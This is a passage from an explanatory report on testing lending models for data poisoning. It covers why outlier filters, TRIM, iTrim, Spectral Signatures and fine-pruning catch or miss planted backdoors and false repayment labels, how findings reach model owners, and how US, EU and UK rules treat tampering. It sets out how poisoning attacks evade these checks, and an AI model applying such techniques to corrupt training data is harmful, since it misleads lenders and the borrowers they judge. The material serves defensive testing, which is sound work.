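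The index for builders alone is far above the threshold, but a lender that monitors hundreds of segments will get false alarms from the small ones. For a segment with 50 applicants in each period, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.16.

### Outlier filters can remove the wrong people

Outlier filters look for records with unusual field values. Two common ones are Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after a few splits, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar records and flags any record outside them.

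Tajalli and colleagues tested Isolation Forest and DBSCAN against their backdoor on census data with 520 poisoned records and 25,528 clean ones. Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, all of them clean. Choosing 520 at random would have caught about 10 poisoned ones. DBSCAN caught 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, so it flagged clean records at about three times the rate of poisoned ones. The filters probably failed because they are designed to flag outliers, and the backdoor's trigger keeps records close to common values.

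The team also tested Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that prepares data and trains models automatically. It gave no warning about any of their five poisoned datasets, which included bank-marketing and card-fraud data. The resulting models had attack success rates of 97% to 100%.

A filter that deletes unusual records can also delete those of honest borrowers with thin credit files. Someone with one account and a six-month history looks unusual next to people with ten accounts and twenty years of payments. Suppose 10,000 of the invented lender's 200,000 borrowers have thin files, and a filter deletes the most unusual 2% of all records. If half of those 4,000 records belong to thin-file borrowers, the filter removes 20% of thin-file borrowers and about 1% of everyone else. The lender then has less data for training its next model to predict which thin-file applicants will repay, and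 might decline more of them. Many would be young people or recent immigrants.

To measure the effect of deleting honest records, the tester can run the filter on the unaltered copy of the data, retrain the model and compare its approvals with those of the clean baseline. Reporting the share of honest records deleted from each group also helps, because a low overall share can hide heavy losses in a small group.

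### TRIM drops the records that fit worst

A model can also help to find its own bad data. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, works like this:

1. Decide how many records, p, to treat as poisoned.
2. Fit the model to a random subset that leaves out p records.
3. Compute the model's error on every record, including those it left out.
4. Keep all but the p records with the largest errors.
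5. Refit the model to the records it kept.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the error on the kept records stops changing.

In the earlier example, a lender charges everyone the average rate, and its data contains nine clean loans at 12% and a false one at 22%. With p set to 1, the random subset might leave out a clean loan and keep the false one, which would make the first average 13.1%. The false loan is then 8.9 points from the average, and each clean loan is 1.1 points from it. TRIM drops the false loan, the average falls to 12%, and the next round changes nothing.

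Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM with ridge regression and LASSO on their LendingClub, medical and house-price data. They ran it against the strongest version of their search on each, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in all cases.

Three older methods, Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI, did much worse, and none worked consistently across the three datasets. Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors. RANSAC fits models to random subsets and looks for one that fits most records. RONI rejects a record if adding it makes the model noticeably worse on a validation set, which rarely happens when each record has only a small effect. With ridge regression on house prices, Huber's error was more than three times that of the undefended poisoned model.

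TRIM had an important advantage in these tests because the experimenters gave it the true number of poisoned records. A lender wouldn't know that number, or even whether any records were poisoned.

### iTrim estimates how much to remove

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured how a wrong guess of the poisoning rate affects TRIM. They poisoned the same three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. When the guess was too low, false records stayed in the data, and when it was too high, TRIM deleted honest records needed to train the model. Either mistake increased the error on clean test data.

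Their improved version, iTrim, runs TRIM at several guesses and compares the errors on the records it keeps. Raising the guess reduces this error sharply while false records remain, but only slightly once they are gone. iTrim looks for the point where the error levels off, defined as a drop of less than 0.001 from one guess to the next, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team tested both methods on 26 datasets, including the LendingClub data, and seven types of regression model. They fixed TRIM's estimate of the poisoning rate at 14% and capped iTrim's at the same figure, while the true rate ranged from 0% to 10%. On average across the datasets, iTrim did better than TRIM at every rate, especially when the true rate was far below 14%. In a separate medical example, poisoning 2% of the records raised the typical error in predicted drug doses from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought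 it back to 8.51.

Without any extra defence, Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 in that example, although it had failed badly against the 2018 attack on house prices. A defence tested against one attack may therefore do much better or worse against another.

iTrim would struggle with smaller attacks. At the invented insider's rate of 0.1%, false records can add at most about 0.001 to the average squared error, which is no more than iTrim's threshold. It would have no clear bend in the curve to find.

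### Why TRIM could make a default model worse

These studies predicted numbers such as interest rates. A model that predicts default has a different problem, because honest defaults also fit badly.

Suppose the model gives a builder a 7.5% risk of default, and the builder defaults. The correct label is 1, so the error is 0.925. If an insider relabels the loan as repaid, the label becomes 0 and the error falls to 0.075. TRIM discards the records with the largest errors, so it would keep the false record and delete correctly labelled defaults, starting with those the model had rated safest. A model retrained on the remaining records would underestimate risk even more.

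iTrim could be worse still. At the invented lender, 5% of all loans defaulted, and nearly all the large errors come from them. The error would drop steeply until iTrim had removed about 5% of the records and then flatten, so iTrim could mistake every real default for poison.

A check that compares each label with those of similar borrowers would have the same problem. If 7.5% of similar borrowers defaulted, the 20 nearest neighbours of a correctly labelled default would include 18.5 repaid loans on average, so its label would look wrong, while a false "repaid" label would look normal.

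This is arithmetic rather than an experiment, and someone could adapt these methods to rare defaults. But the 2018 result is good evidence only for models that set prices. Before using TRIM on a model that predicts defaults, a tester should check the labels of the records TRIM deletes.

### Looking inside neural networks

Spectral Signatures searches for backdoors in the values that a neural network computes internally. Poisoned records may look ordinary in the original data but similar to one another inside the network, because the network responds to the same trigger in each. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the method, the tester collects the internal values, h, for all records in a class, finds the direction v in which they vary most, and scores each record by

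$$(h-\bar{h})\cdot v$$

where h̄ is the class average. Records with unusually high scores are suspects.

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) applied this to one of their neural networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, the later version of the study that planted triggers in LendingClub loans. They report a notable separation between poisoned and clean records on most of their data, including the loans. The main exception was particle-physics data with the trigger made of ordinary values, where the two groups overlapped.

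The researchers knew which records were poisoned and could mark them on the charts. A lender would see one unmarked distribution and have to decide whether a bump in it was suspicious. In the forest data, a class that the attacker hadn't targeted had a similar bump, which could lead a lender to delete clean records.

Newer tests by Tajalli and colleagues were less encouraging. The researchers gave the defence the true poisoning rate and let it remove one and a half times that share of the records. It still failed in more than 75% of cases, though it caught most of the poisoned records in the bank-marketing data. In most cases it also deleted about as many records from classes the attacker hadn't targeted. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, two other defences that look for signs of a backdoor in the trained network, detected none of the attacks.

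In fine-pruning, the defender instead tries to repair the model by removing the neurons that respond least to clean records, then training the rest a little more on clean data. On forest data, Pleiter and colleagues had to remove half of the output neurons in the layers they pruned. After retraining on 20,000 clean records, the attack success rate had fallen from 99.7% to 4.2%, and accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. The researchers could measure attack success and stop pruning when it dropped, but a lender that doesn't know the trigger can't measure it.

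Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the neurons in parts of two networks. The table shows their results on the three datasets closest to lending when 2% of the records were poisoned.

| Dataset | Network | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 23.3% | 80.9% |
| Bank marketing | SAINT | 100% | 99.96% | 86.9% |
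| Card fraud | FT-Transformer | 99.98% | 0.15% | 99.95% |
| Card fraud | SAINT | 99.9% | 91.5% | 99.95% |
| Census income | FT-Transformer | 99.6% | 25.4% | 85.3% |
| Census income | SAINT | 93.4% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

Pruning largely worked on one network but did little on the other. A clean model might have put some of the remaining 23% and 25% of records in the attacker's class anyway.

Neither study tested Spectral Signatures or fine-pruning on boosted trees. Boosted trees have no neurons to inspect or prune, so the many lenders that use them couldn't apply these methods without changing them. Attackers who know which defence a lender uses can often weaken it, so a test in which the attacker ignores the defence gives close to a best-case result.

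### A second model trained on trusted data

The weakness of using a poisoned model to look for poison is that the model has already learned from the false labels. Dey and Islam measured how much this matters with a check that compares each picture's label with the labels of similar pictures. They ran the check on the same pictures but varied the model used to measure similarity. With the poisoned model, the check had an AUC of 0.546 for distinguishing false labels from true ones, barely better than chance. With a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, the AUC was 0.967.

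Their filters also differed in how much honest data they deleted. On one version of the attack, a published defence called SPECTRE reduced attack success to about 1%, but deleted 20% of every class. At that rate, the invented lender would lose 2,000 of its 10,000 records of defaults. A filter based on the public image model deleted only 6% of the pictures, with slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower attack success. On three harder versions of the attack, about a quarter of the attack's success remained.

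A lender can apply the same idea by training a second model on data it trusts and looking for segments where the two models disagree. The trusted data might be an archived copy from before an attacker had access, though borrowers' behaviour may have changed since then. The lender could also check a random sample of recent loans against evidence from outside its systems.

The lender would need to verify a fairly large sample to catch the poisoning. If the invented lender verified 20,000 loans, it would expect about 400 to be to builders, with 30 defaults. The poisoned data, in which only 2.5% of builders defaulted, would imply 10. That difference is far too large to be chance. With only 2,000 verified loans, the lender would find about 3 defaults where the poisoned data implied 1. Even if the 2.5% rate were correct, 3 or more defaults would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so a lender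 that flagged such results across 100 similar segments would get around eight false alarms.

### Waiting for the defaults

Eventually, loans that the poisoned model wrongly approved start to default. In the invented test, the poisoned model predicted 10 defaults on 400 later loans to builders, and 30 occurred. If defaults were spread evenly over the year, the lender would have seen about 15 defaults after six months instead of the predicted 5. If the model's prediction were correct, the probability of at least 15 defaults by then would be less than one in 4,000.

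Someone watching only the total number of defaults would probably miss the poisoning. Among 20,000 later loans with a 5% default rate, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 31, so 20 extra defaults are within normal variation.

Monitoring also has to use the payments themselves, because an insider who is still editing labels could make later outcomes match the predictions. Monitoring can't reveal that a model is wrongly declining a whole segment, because the lender doesn't see whether declined applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

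The tester can measure the time to detection without waiting a year by replaying past loans month by month, giving the monitoring staff only what they would have known at each point. If the alarm comes after six months, the tester should also report how many loans the poisoned model approved in that time.

### What a certified bound promises

All these checks can miss false records. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that poisoning can't do more than a stated amount of damage, as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. The bound holds even if the lender never finds the false records.

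Jagielski and colleagues proved one for TRIM. If α is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones, then

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat{\theta}) \le \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) L(D_{tr},\theta^*)$$

The left side is the defended model's mean squared error on D′, a subset of the clean data that leaves out a share α. L is the training loss of a model fitted to all the clean data. For ordinary least squares, L is that model's mean squared error, so when α is 20%, the defended model's error on D′ can be at most 1.25 times as large. The proof covers the best possible solution to TRIM's optimization problem, which the algorithm may not find.

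A bound on average error can allow serious harm to a small segment. Lowering the predicted risk of 4,000 builders by 5 percentage points adds 4,000 × 0.05², or 10, to a total squared error of about 9,500. This increase of roughly 0.1% is about what the bound allows at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The bound also leaves out 200 of the clean loans.

Other bounds apply to individual decisions. Suppose the invented lender uses loan numbers to divide its 200,000 loans into 101 groups, trains a model on each group and follows the majority vote. If 80 models decline an applicant and 21 approve her, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to get her approved. Each false record falls into only one group and can change only that model's vote, so 29 false records can't change the decision, whatever they contain. For an applicant near the cut-off, with a vote of 52 to 49, the bound is only one false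 record.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) concerns guarantees for decision trees trained with differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. At a typical strict setting, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For ten records, the limit is e, or about 2.7. For 200, it is e^20, almost 500 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

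These guarantees reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Each of the 101 voting models would learn from about 1,980 loans, only 99 of which defaulted, so the lender would probably make worse decisions in return for protection against a few dozen false records.

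## How are the findings reported to the people who answer for the model?

The security tester can show that a poisoning attack works but usually can't fix the weakness it exploits. Other people decide who may edit labels, when to retrain the model and how the lender uses it. Most of them didn't see the test, so they have to rely on a written finding. It records the weakness, the evidence for it, its severity, who is responsible for fixing it, the due date and the test the fix must pass before the finding is closed.

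### What a finding contains

A finding starts with the assumed scenario, including who the attacker is, which fields or labels they can change, and what they need to know. It then gives the number of false records, the poisoning rate, and the effect on decisions compared with the clean baseline, with a range for the variation between training runs. The reader also needs to know which of the lender's checks the tester ran and whether any caught the false records in time.

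An attack can affect loans outside the segment the tester targeted. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests assessing model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may rely on the same data. A false "repaid" label may reach the models that set interest rates and forecast losses, so the finding should list every model trained on the same labels.

The finding also has to state the limits of the test. FinRegLab warns that looking at a scoring model in isolation misses how much other rules and processes limit or override its decisions. If the tester checked only the model's score, a manual review might have reversed some of the extra approvals.

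The remaining entries are the remedy, its owner, the due date and the condition for closing the finding. The remedy should have one owner, because two owners can each wait for the other to act.

### A finding written out in full

The example below uses the invented insider who relabelled half of the defaults on home-repair loans. Every number and date in it is invented.

| Entry | False "repaid" labels on home-repair loans (all numbers and dates invented) |
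|---|---|
| Scenario | An employee relabels 300 defaulted home-repair loans as repaid before the next retraining, so that the new model approves more of these applicants. |
| Access assumed | Permission to write to the training table, which 14 people have. The employee knows the loan-purpose field and the cut-off but doesn't need the model's code. |
| Poisoning rate | 0.15% (300 of 200,000 records), or half of the segment's 600 defaults |
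| Effect on approvals | Up from 40% to 55% of home-repair applicants, averaged over 20 clean and 20 poisoned models. A single clean model and a single poisoned one would usually differ by 10 to 20 points. |
| Control | Relabelling 300 randomly chosen defaults gives 40.4%. |
| Expected loss | $810,000 a year before interest income; $540,000 to $1.08 million if the rise is 10 to 20 points |
| Lender's checks | Validation and the stability index raised no alarm. Monthly monitoring, replayed on past loans, raised one after six months. The lender does not compare labels with payments before retraining. |
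| Affected portfolio | 10,000 home-repair applications a year. The pricing and collections models use the same labels. |
| Limits of the test | It covers one retraining and leaves out manual review. The default rate among the extra borrowers is an estimate. The tester did not look for real tampering. |
| Severity | Impact 3 out of 5, feasibility 4, chance of going unnoticed 4 |
| Remedy | Compare every label with the payment records before retraining. Cut write access from 14 people to 2, and keep the change log where neither can edit it. |
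| Owner | The head of personal lending, as model risk owner |
| Due date | 26 February 2027, before the March retraining |
| Condition for closure | On a fresh copy, with false labels in a segment that the staff don't know about, the comparison flags at least 90% of 300 false labels before training. |

The expected loss comes from a short calculation. If approvals rise from 40% to 55% among 10,000 applicants a year, the lender makes 1,500 more loans. At $5,000 each, with an 18% default rate and a 60% loss on default, that gives

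$$1{,}500 \times \$5{,}000 \times 0.18 \times 0.60 = \$810{,}000$$

The assumed default rate is higher than the 15% on past home-repair loans because a clean model would have declined the extra borrowers.

Interest would cover part of the loss. If these were twelve-month loans at 15%, the 1,230 borrowers who repaid would each pay about $415 in interest, or roughly $511,000 in total, leaving a net loss of about $299,000 before the lender's funding and staff costs. An owner who saw only the loss before interest might spend too much on the remedy. The net loss depends on the interest rate, which an owner might forget if shown that figure alone.

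The tester also needs to explain the range. Suppose the approval rate has a standard deviation of 1.2 points among the clean models and 2 points among the poisoned ones. With 20 models of each kind, the tester knows the average rise to within about 1 point. But the lender will put only one retrained model into use, and the rise between a single pair of models can be 5 points above or below the average. The wider range is therefore more useful to the owner for estimating next year's losses.

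### One severity score can hide a guess

The severity entry has separate grades for impact, feasibility and the chance that nobody notices. Many organisations would combine them into one score. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product can fail, engineers multiply grades for harm, frequency and difficulty of detection. The grades in the example would give 3 × 4 × 4, or 48 out of a possible 125.

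Suppose the security team then discovers that nobody can write to the training table without a colleague's approval. The feasibility grade drops from 4 to 1, and the score drops from 48 to 12. A committee shown only the score of 48 would have had no reason to ask about access, the weakest part of the evidence.

Very different weaknesses can also get the same score. An intruder who alters both the loan system and the training data might rate 4 for impact, 2 for feasibility and 4 for going unnoticed. A broker who writes false job titles might rate 2, 4 and 4. Both score 32, but the first calls for better access controls and the second for checks on brokers. Multiplying the grades is also doubtful, because a 4 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much as a 2.

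Using money instead of grades doesn't remove the guess. If an attack has an even chance of going unnoticed, the expected yearly loss is $810,000 × 0.5 × the chance that someone attempts it that year:

| Chance of an attempt in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $81,000 |
| 1 in 50 | $8,100 |
| 1 in 500 | $810 |

A remedy that costs $20,000 a year would be well worth the money in the first row but not in the other two. Nobody has the data to choose among the rows, because there appears to be no public, confirmed case of a poisoned lending model.

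It helps to report the three grades (impact, access and the chance of an attempt) side by side, with the reason for each. The tester measured the impact, and the security team can count the people with access, but the chance that one of them would try is a guess and should be labelled as one. The owner can still act on what is known, for example by removing write access from 12 people who don't need it, which takes little effort whatever the chance of an attack.

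### Fix, restrict, monitor or accept

The owner can **fix** the weakness by checking labels against payments and cutting access, as recommended in the finding. If this can't be done before the next retraining, the lender could temporarily keep using the old model or choose another response.

**Restricting** the model's use by capping the number of loans may leave most of the loss in place. Suppose the owner caps home-repair lending at 4,000 loans a year, the number a clean model would approve, and the poisoned model approves those 4,000 people plus the 1,500 others. If the lender makes loans in the order that applications arrive, about 1,090 of the 4,000 loans would go to people the clean model would have declined, so the cap would prevent only about a quarter of the expected loss from these borrowers. Sending home-repair applications to manual review would target the problem better but take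 more staff time.

Monitoring reduces the loss but does not prevent all of it. If the alarm comes after six months, the lender will already have made about 750 extra loans, with an expected loss of $405,000, but it can still avoid making the rest.

The owner can also **accept** the risk, with a written reason and a review date. This may be sensible if the lender plans to replace the model soon. Without a review date, though, the acceptance can remain in force after the person who signed it has left or the facts it relied on have changed.

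The Federal Reserve's guidance describes similar options for banks that urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. These banks can tell the people affected about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

### The retest should include a harder attack

After the fix, a tester repeats the attack on a fresh copy of the data. The staff who run the comparison shouldn't know which segment the tester chose, and whoever built the fix shouldn't judge whether it passed.

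The closure condition requires the lender to correct 90% of the false labels, rather than all of them, because that is enough to stop this attack. If the lender corrects 270 of the 300 false labels, 30 remain, and the recorded default rate for home-repair loans is 14.25% instead of 15%. Even if an insider relabelled all 600 defaults, only 60 false labels would remain after the check, and the recorded rate would be 13.5%. Both rates are well above the lender's 8% cut-off.

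The tester should also try an attack that takes the fix into account, such as altering the payment records to match the false labels. Because that attack requires access to a second system, the tester should report it as a separate finding with a different feasibility grade. The first finding can still close if it meets its original condition. If new attacks kept it open, the owner could complete the agreed remedy and still have the finding open indefinitely.

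### From the tester to the committee

A finding usually goes first to the developer, who checks that the tester used the right data and settings. The validator reproduces the main result and challenges the severity grades. The model risk owner then chooses a response, and the security team handles access and logs. A committee reviews overdue findings and any risk too large for the owner to accept alone.

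A poisoning finding will meet much more resistance if it is reported the day before a retrained model goes into use than if it is reported a month earlier. FinRegLab reports that many banks let validators comment on major design choices while developers are still building a model, because a serious objection at the end means major rework and delay.

In the worked example, this route is flawed because the attacker is an employee who can write to the training table, and the developers may be among the 14 people who can. The tester should therefore give the access details to the security team before anyone else. If the tester finds labels in the original data that contradict the payments, they should also report those straight to the security team, as a possible incident rather than a finding.

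The lender can divide the details like this:

| Reader | What they need | What the lender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results, data version, settings and remedy | Names of accounts with write access, gaps in the logs |
| Validator | The full method and results, including code to repeat the test | Names of accounts with write access |
| Security team | Everything, including the list of altered records | Nothing |
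| Model risk owner | The full finding | Attack code and the list of altered records |
| Committee | Severity, expected loss, owner, due date and response | The steps of the attack and the gaps in the logs |

Too much secrecy would also cause problems, because the model's owner needs to know what access the tester assumed before questioning the feasibility grade, and a validator can't offer effective challenge without being able to repeat the test.

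US bank supervisors now take similar precautions with material they request. In July 2026, the three federal banking agencies agreed on how to handle highly sensitive information during examinations. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives detailed penetration-test results as one example of such information. A detailed poisoning finding seems similar enough to qualify, although the agencies don't appear to have said so.

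The bank itself has to flag the material. According to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*, examiners may then read it at the bank or accept a redacted version, but with their supervisors' approval they can still decide that they need to keep it. Mondaq suggests the policy may be partly a response to a breach disclosed in April 2025, in which an intruder read emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) also commits the agencies to telling affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours, subject to legal considerations.

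### The US guidance never mentions tampering

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the first two had issued in 2011. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, covers traditional statistical models and machine-learning models like the lending models described here. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own.

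The new guidance doesn't mention adversarial tests, tampering, data poisoning or security. A lender that wants to fit a poisoning test into it has to rely on its general principles.

Effective challenge is the most useful of these because it includes the standing to get a model changed. The guidance also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. A lender could therefore have a security tester work with its validators without reorganising its staff.

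How much scrutiny a model gets depends on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure to it, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch whether its use grows. A main lending model is unlikely to be immaterial, since FinRegLab notes that banks often treat credit underwriting as one of their highest-risk uses of models. Although home-repair loans are only 2% of the invented lender's book, its exposure covers the whole book because the same model decides all the loans.

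Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Like monitoring, it can detect tampering only if the validator takes the outcomes from payment records instead of the training labels.

According to the guidance, documentation can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The bank can easily record a poisoning finding in the same system, along with the date an accepted risk expires.

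Vendor models are harder to test. According to the guidance, a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but the general principles still apply. A tester who can't retrain the model can't run a poisoning test on it, so the lender could ask the vendor for its test results, monitor defaults closely, and record the missing test as a limitation.

The guidance says that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it, though a footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. Even at $8,000 each, the invented lender's 200,000 loans would total only $1.6 billion, so the guidance would not normally be aimed at this lender unless it belonged to a much larger bank or relied heavily on complex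 models.

At the same time, the OCC withdrew some more specific material, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### The OCC's newer framework is mostly about other kinds of AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. According to the National Law Review, the framework names data and model poisoning among the security threats specific to AI. Greenberg Traurig reports in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that it also lists adversarial and red-team testing among the ways to show that controls work.

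But in the new framework's first footnote, the OCC says that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as ordinary lending models, and that the framework is "more applicable" to those that are. This doesn't exclude a boosted-tree model from the framework, especially since the OCC's definition of Super Intelligence covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. An examiner could still ask about poisoning, but could also cite the footnote as a reason not to.

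A bank's examiner has a document that mentions poisoning and red-team tests when the bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications, but the main document on model risk, which applies when the bank uses gradient-boosted trees for the same decisions, mentions neither. This is a little odd, since the trees learn directly from the lender's own repayment labels and may well be easier for the lender's staff to poison than the agent.

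The OCC's framework ranks uses of AI in four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) puts real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors considered in the ranking: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance. None of them directly measures how easily someone could attack the system, so the tiers can't replace the feasibility grade in a finding. The OCC also doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

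### Would an examiner force the lender to act?

US examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice of a weakness that the bank has to address. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have used a narrower test for these notices. The test, set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), requires either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material harm to the bank's finances. A material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits also counts.

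The worked finding would probably not qualify at a large bank, because an expected loss of $810,000 is less than 0.003% of $30 billion in assets. The agencies set a lower threshold for material harm at banks whose size, complexity and activities pose more risk, but this loss would probably still fall below it. At a small bank, the same loss would be a larger share of assets, but the threshold would usually be higher too. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank doesn't have to present to its board.

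A poisoned model that had already led a bank to break a fair-lending law could meet the other part of the legal test. But Crowell & Moring point out that a possible future violation isn't enough by itself, and a red-team test on a copy of the model can show only what might happen. The Federal Reserve has its own policy on these notices.

Some commenters objected that the rule neglected operational risks and weak procedures. In the Federal Register (2026), the agencies replied that examiners can still make observations about weak procedures, and can go further when the problem meets the new test. Most of the pressure to act on a poisoning finding therefore comes from inside the lender.

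### Europe requires protection, and the UK expects accountability

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that legally requires action against data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A bank that builds its own lending model would normally count as its provider and have to comply. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027.

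Even then, some gaps will remain. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit-scoring category, so a fraud model trained on review labels may fall outside that category even when the same labels determine which loans the lending model learns from. Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear how far that covers an employee who is allowed to edit labels, although the passage on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room to argue about how much testing a lender needs.

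In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce model risk. None is specifically about tampering, but the regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk, so there is someone to take a poisoning finding to when two departments disagree about it.

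| Document | Does it cover a boosted-tree lending model? | Does it address data poisoning? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Yes, mainly at large banks | No | Not binding |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Possibly, but it focuses on generative and agentic AI | Yes | A resource for examiners, with no new requirements |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it scores individuals | Yes, in Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 |
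| UK SS1/23 | Yes, at the banks it applies to | Not specifically | Supervisory expectations |

### Does tampering fall between two departments?

Existing model risk management is arguably enough. The April guidance already includes critical assessment of data quality and independent review by experts, so a validator who wants to run a poisoning test doesn't need a new rule. The main remedy in the worked finding, comparing labels with payments, would also catch honest mistakes, so a lender with good data controls might block the attack without having considered attackers. FinRegLab finds that applying model risk principles to machine learning is in many ways not fundamentally different from applying them to older models.

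Supervisors seem to favour this approach. Unnamed sources in The Standard's *U.S. bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* say that US regulators are relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, instead of writing new rules for AI. ProSight's *The OCC’s Two-Sided AI Warning for Banks* argues that the OCC already treats AI, cyber security, fraud and compliance as parts of the same operational risk. Separate rules for poisoning would also cost money to follow, and no case of poisoning in lending has been publicly confirmed.

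The security team and the validators could both do their jobs properly and still miss the attack. The security team, which doesn't retrain models, would review access to the training table and find that the employee who falsified the labels had valid permission. The validators would find that the model's AUC is steady and that its predictions match the recorded defaults, but they don't normally ask whether a colleague has falsified the labels.

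Supervision is similarly divided. The FDIC examines banks' technology in a separate programme, and FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency has asked for comments on how it should assess software vulnerabilities, ransomware and AI threats. The model risk guidance doesn't mention security. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether banks could name the person responsible for a failure. Its author is mostly worried about AI agents, but the question applies equally to the repayment labels used to train a credit model.

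The second case seems the more convincing prediction of what happens when nobody makes a deliberate choice. That doesn't mean lenders need new rules, because the April guidance already recommends identifying who is responsible for each key activity, and a lender can add the integrity of training labels to the list. To check for a gap in responsibility, the lender could remove the owner's name from the worked finding and show the finding separately to the heads of validation and security. If each names the other as the owner, nobody is responsible for the problem yet.
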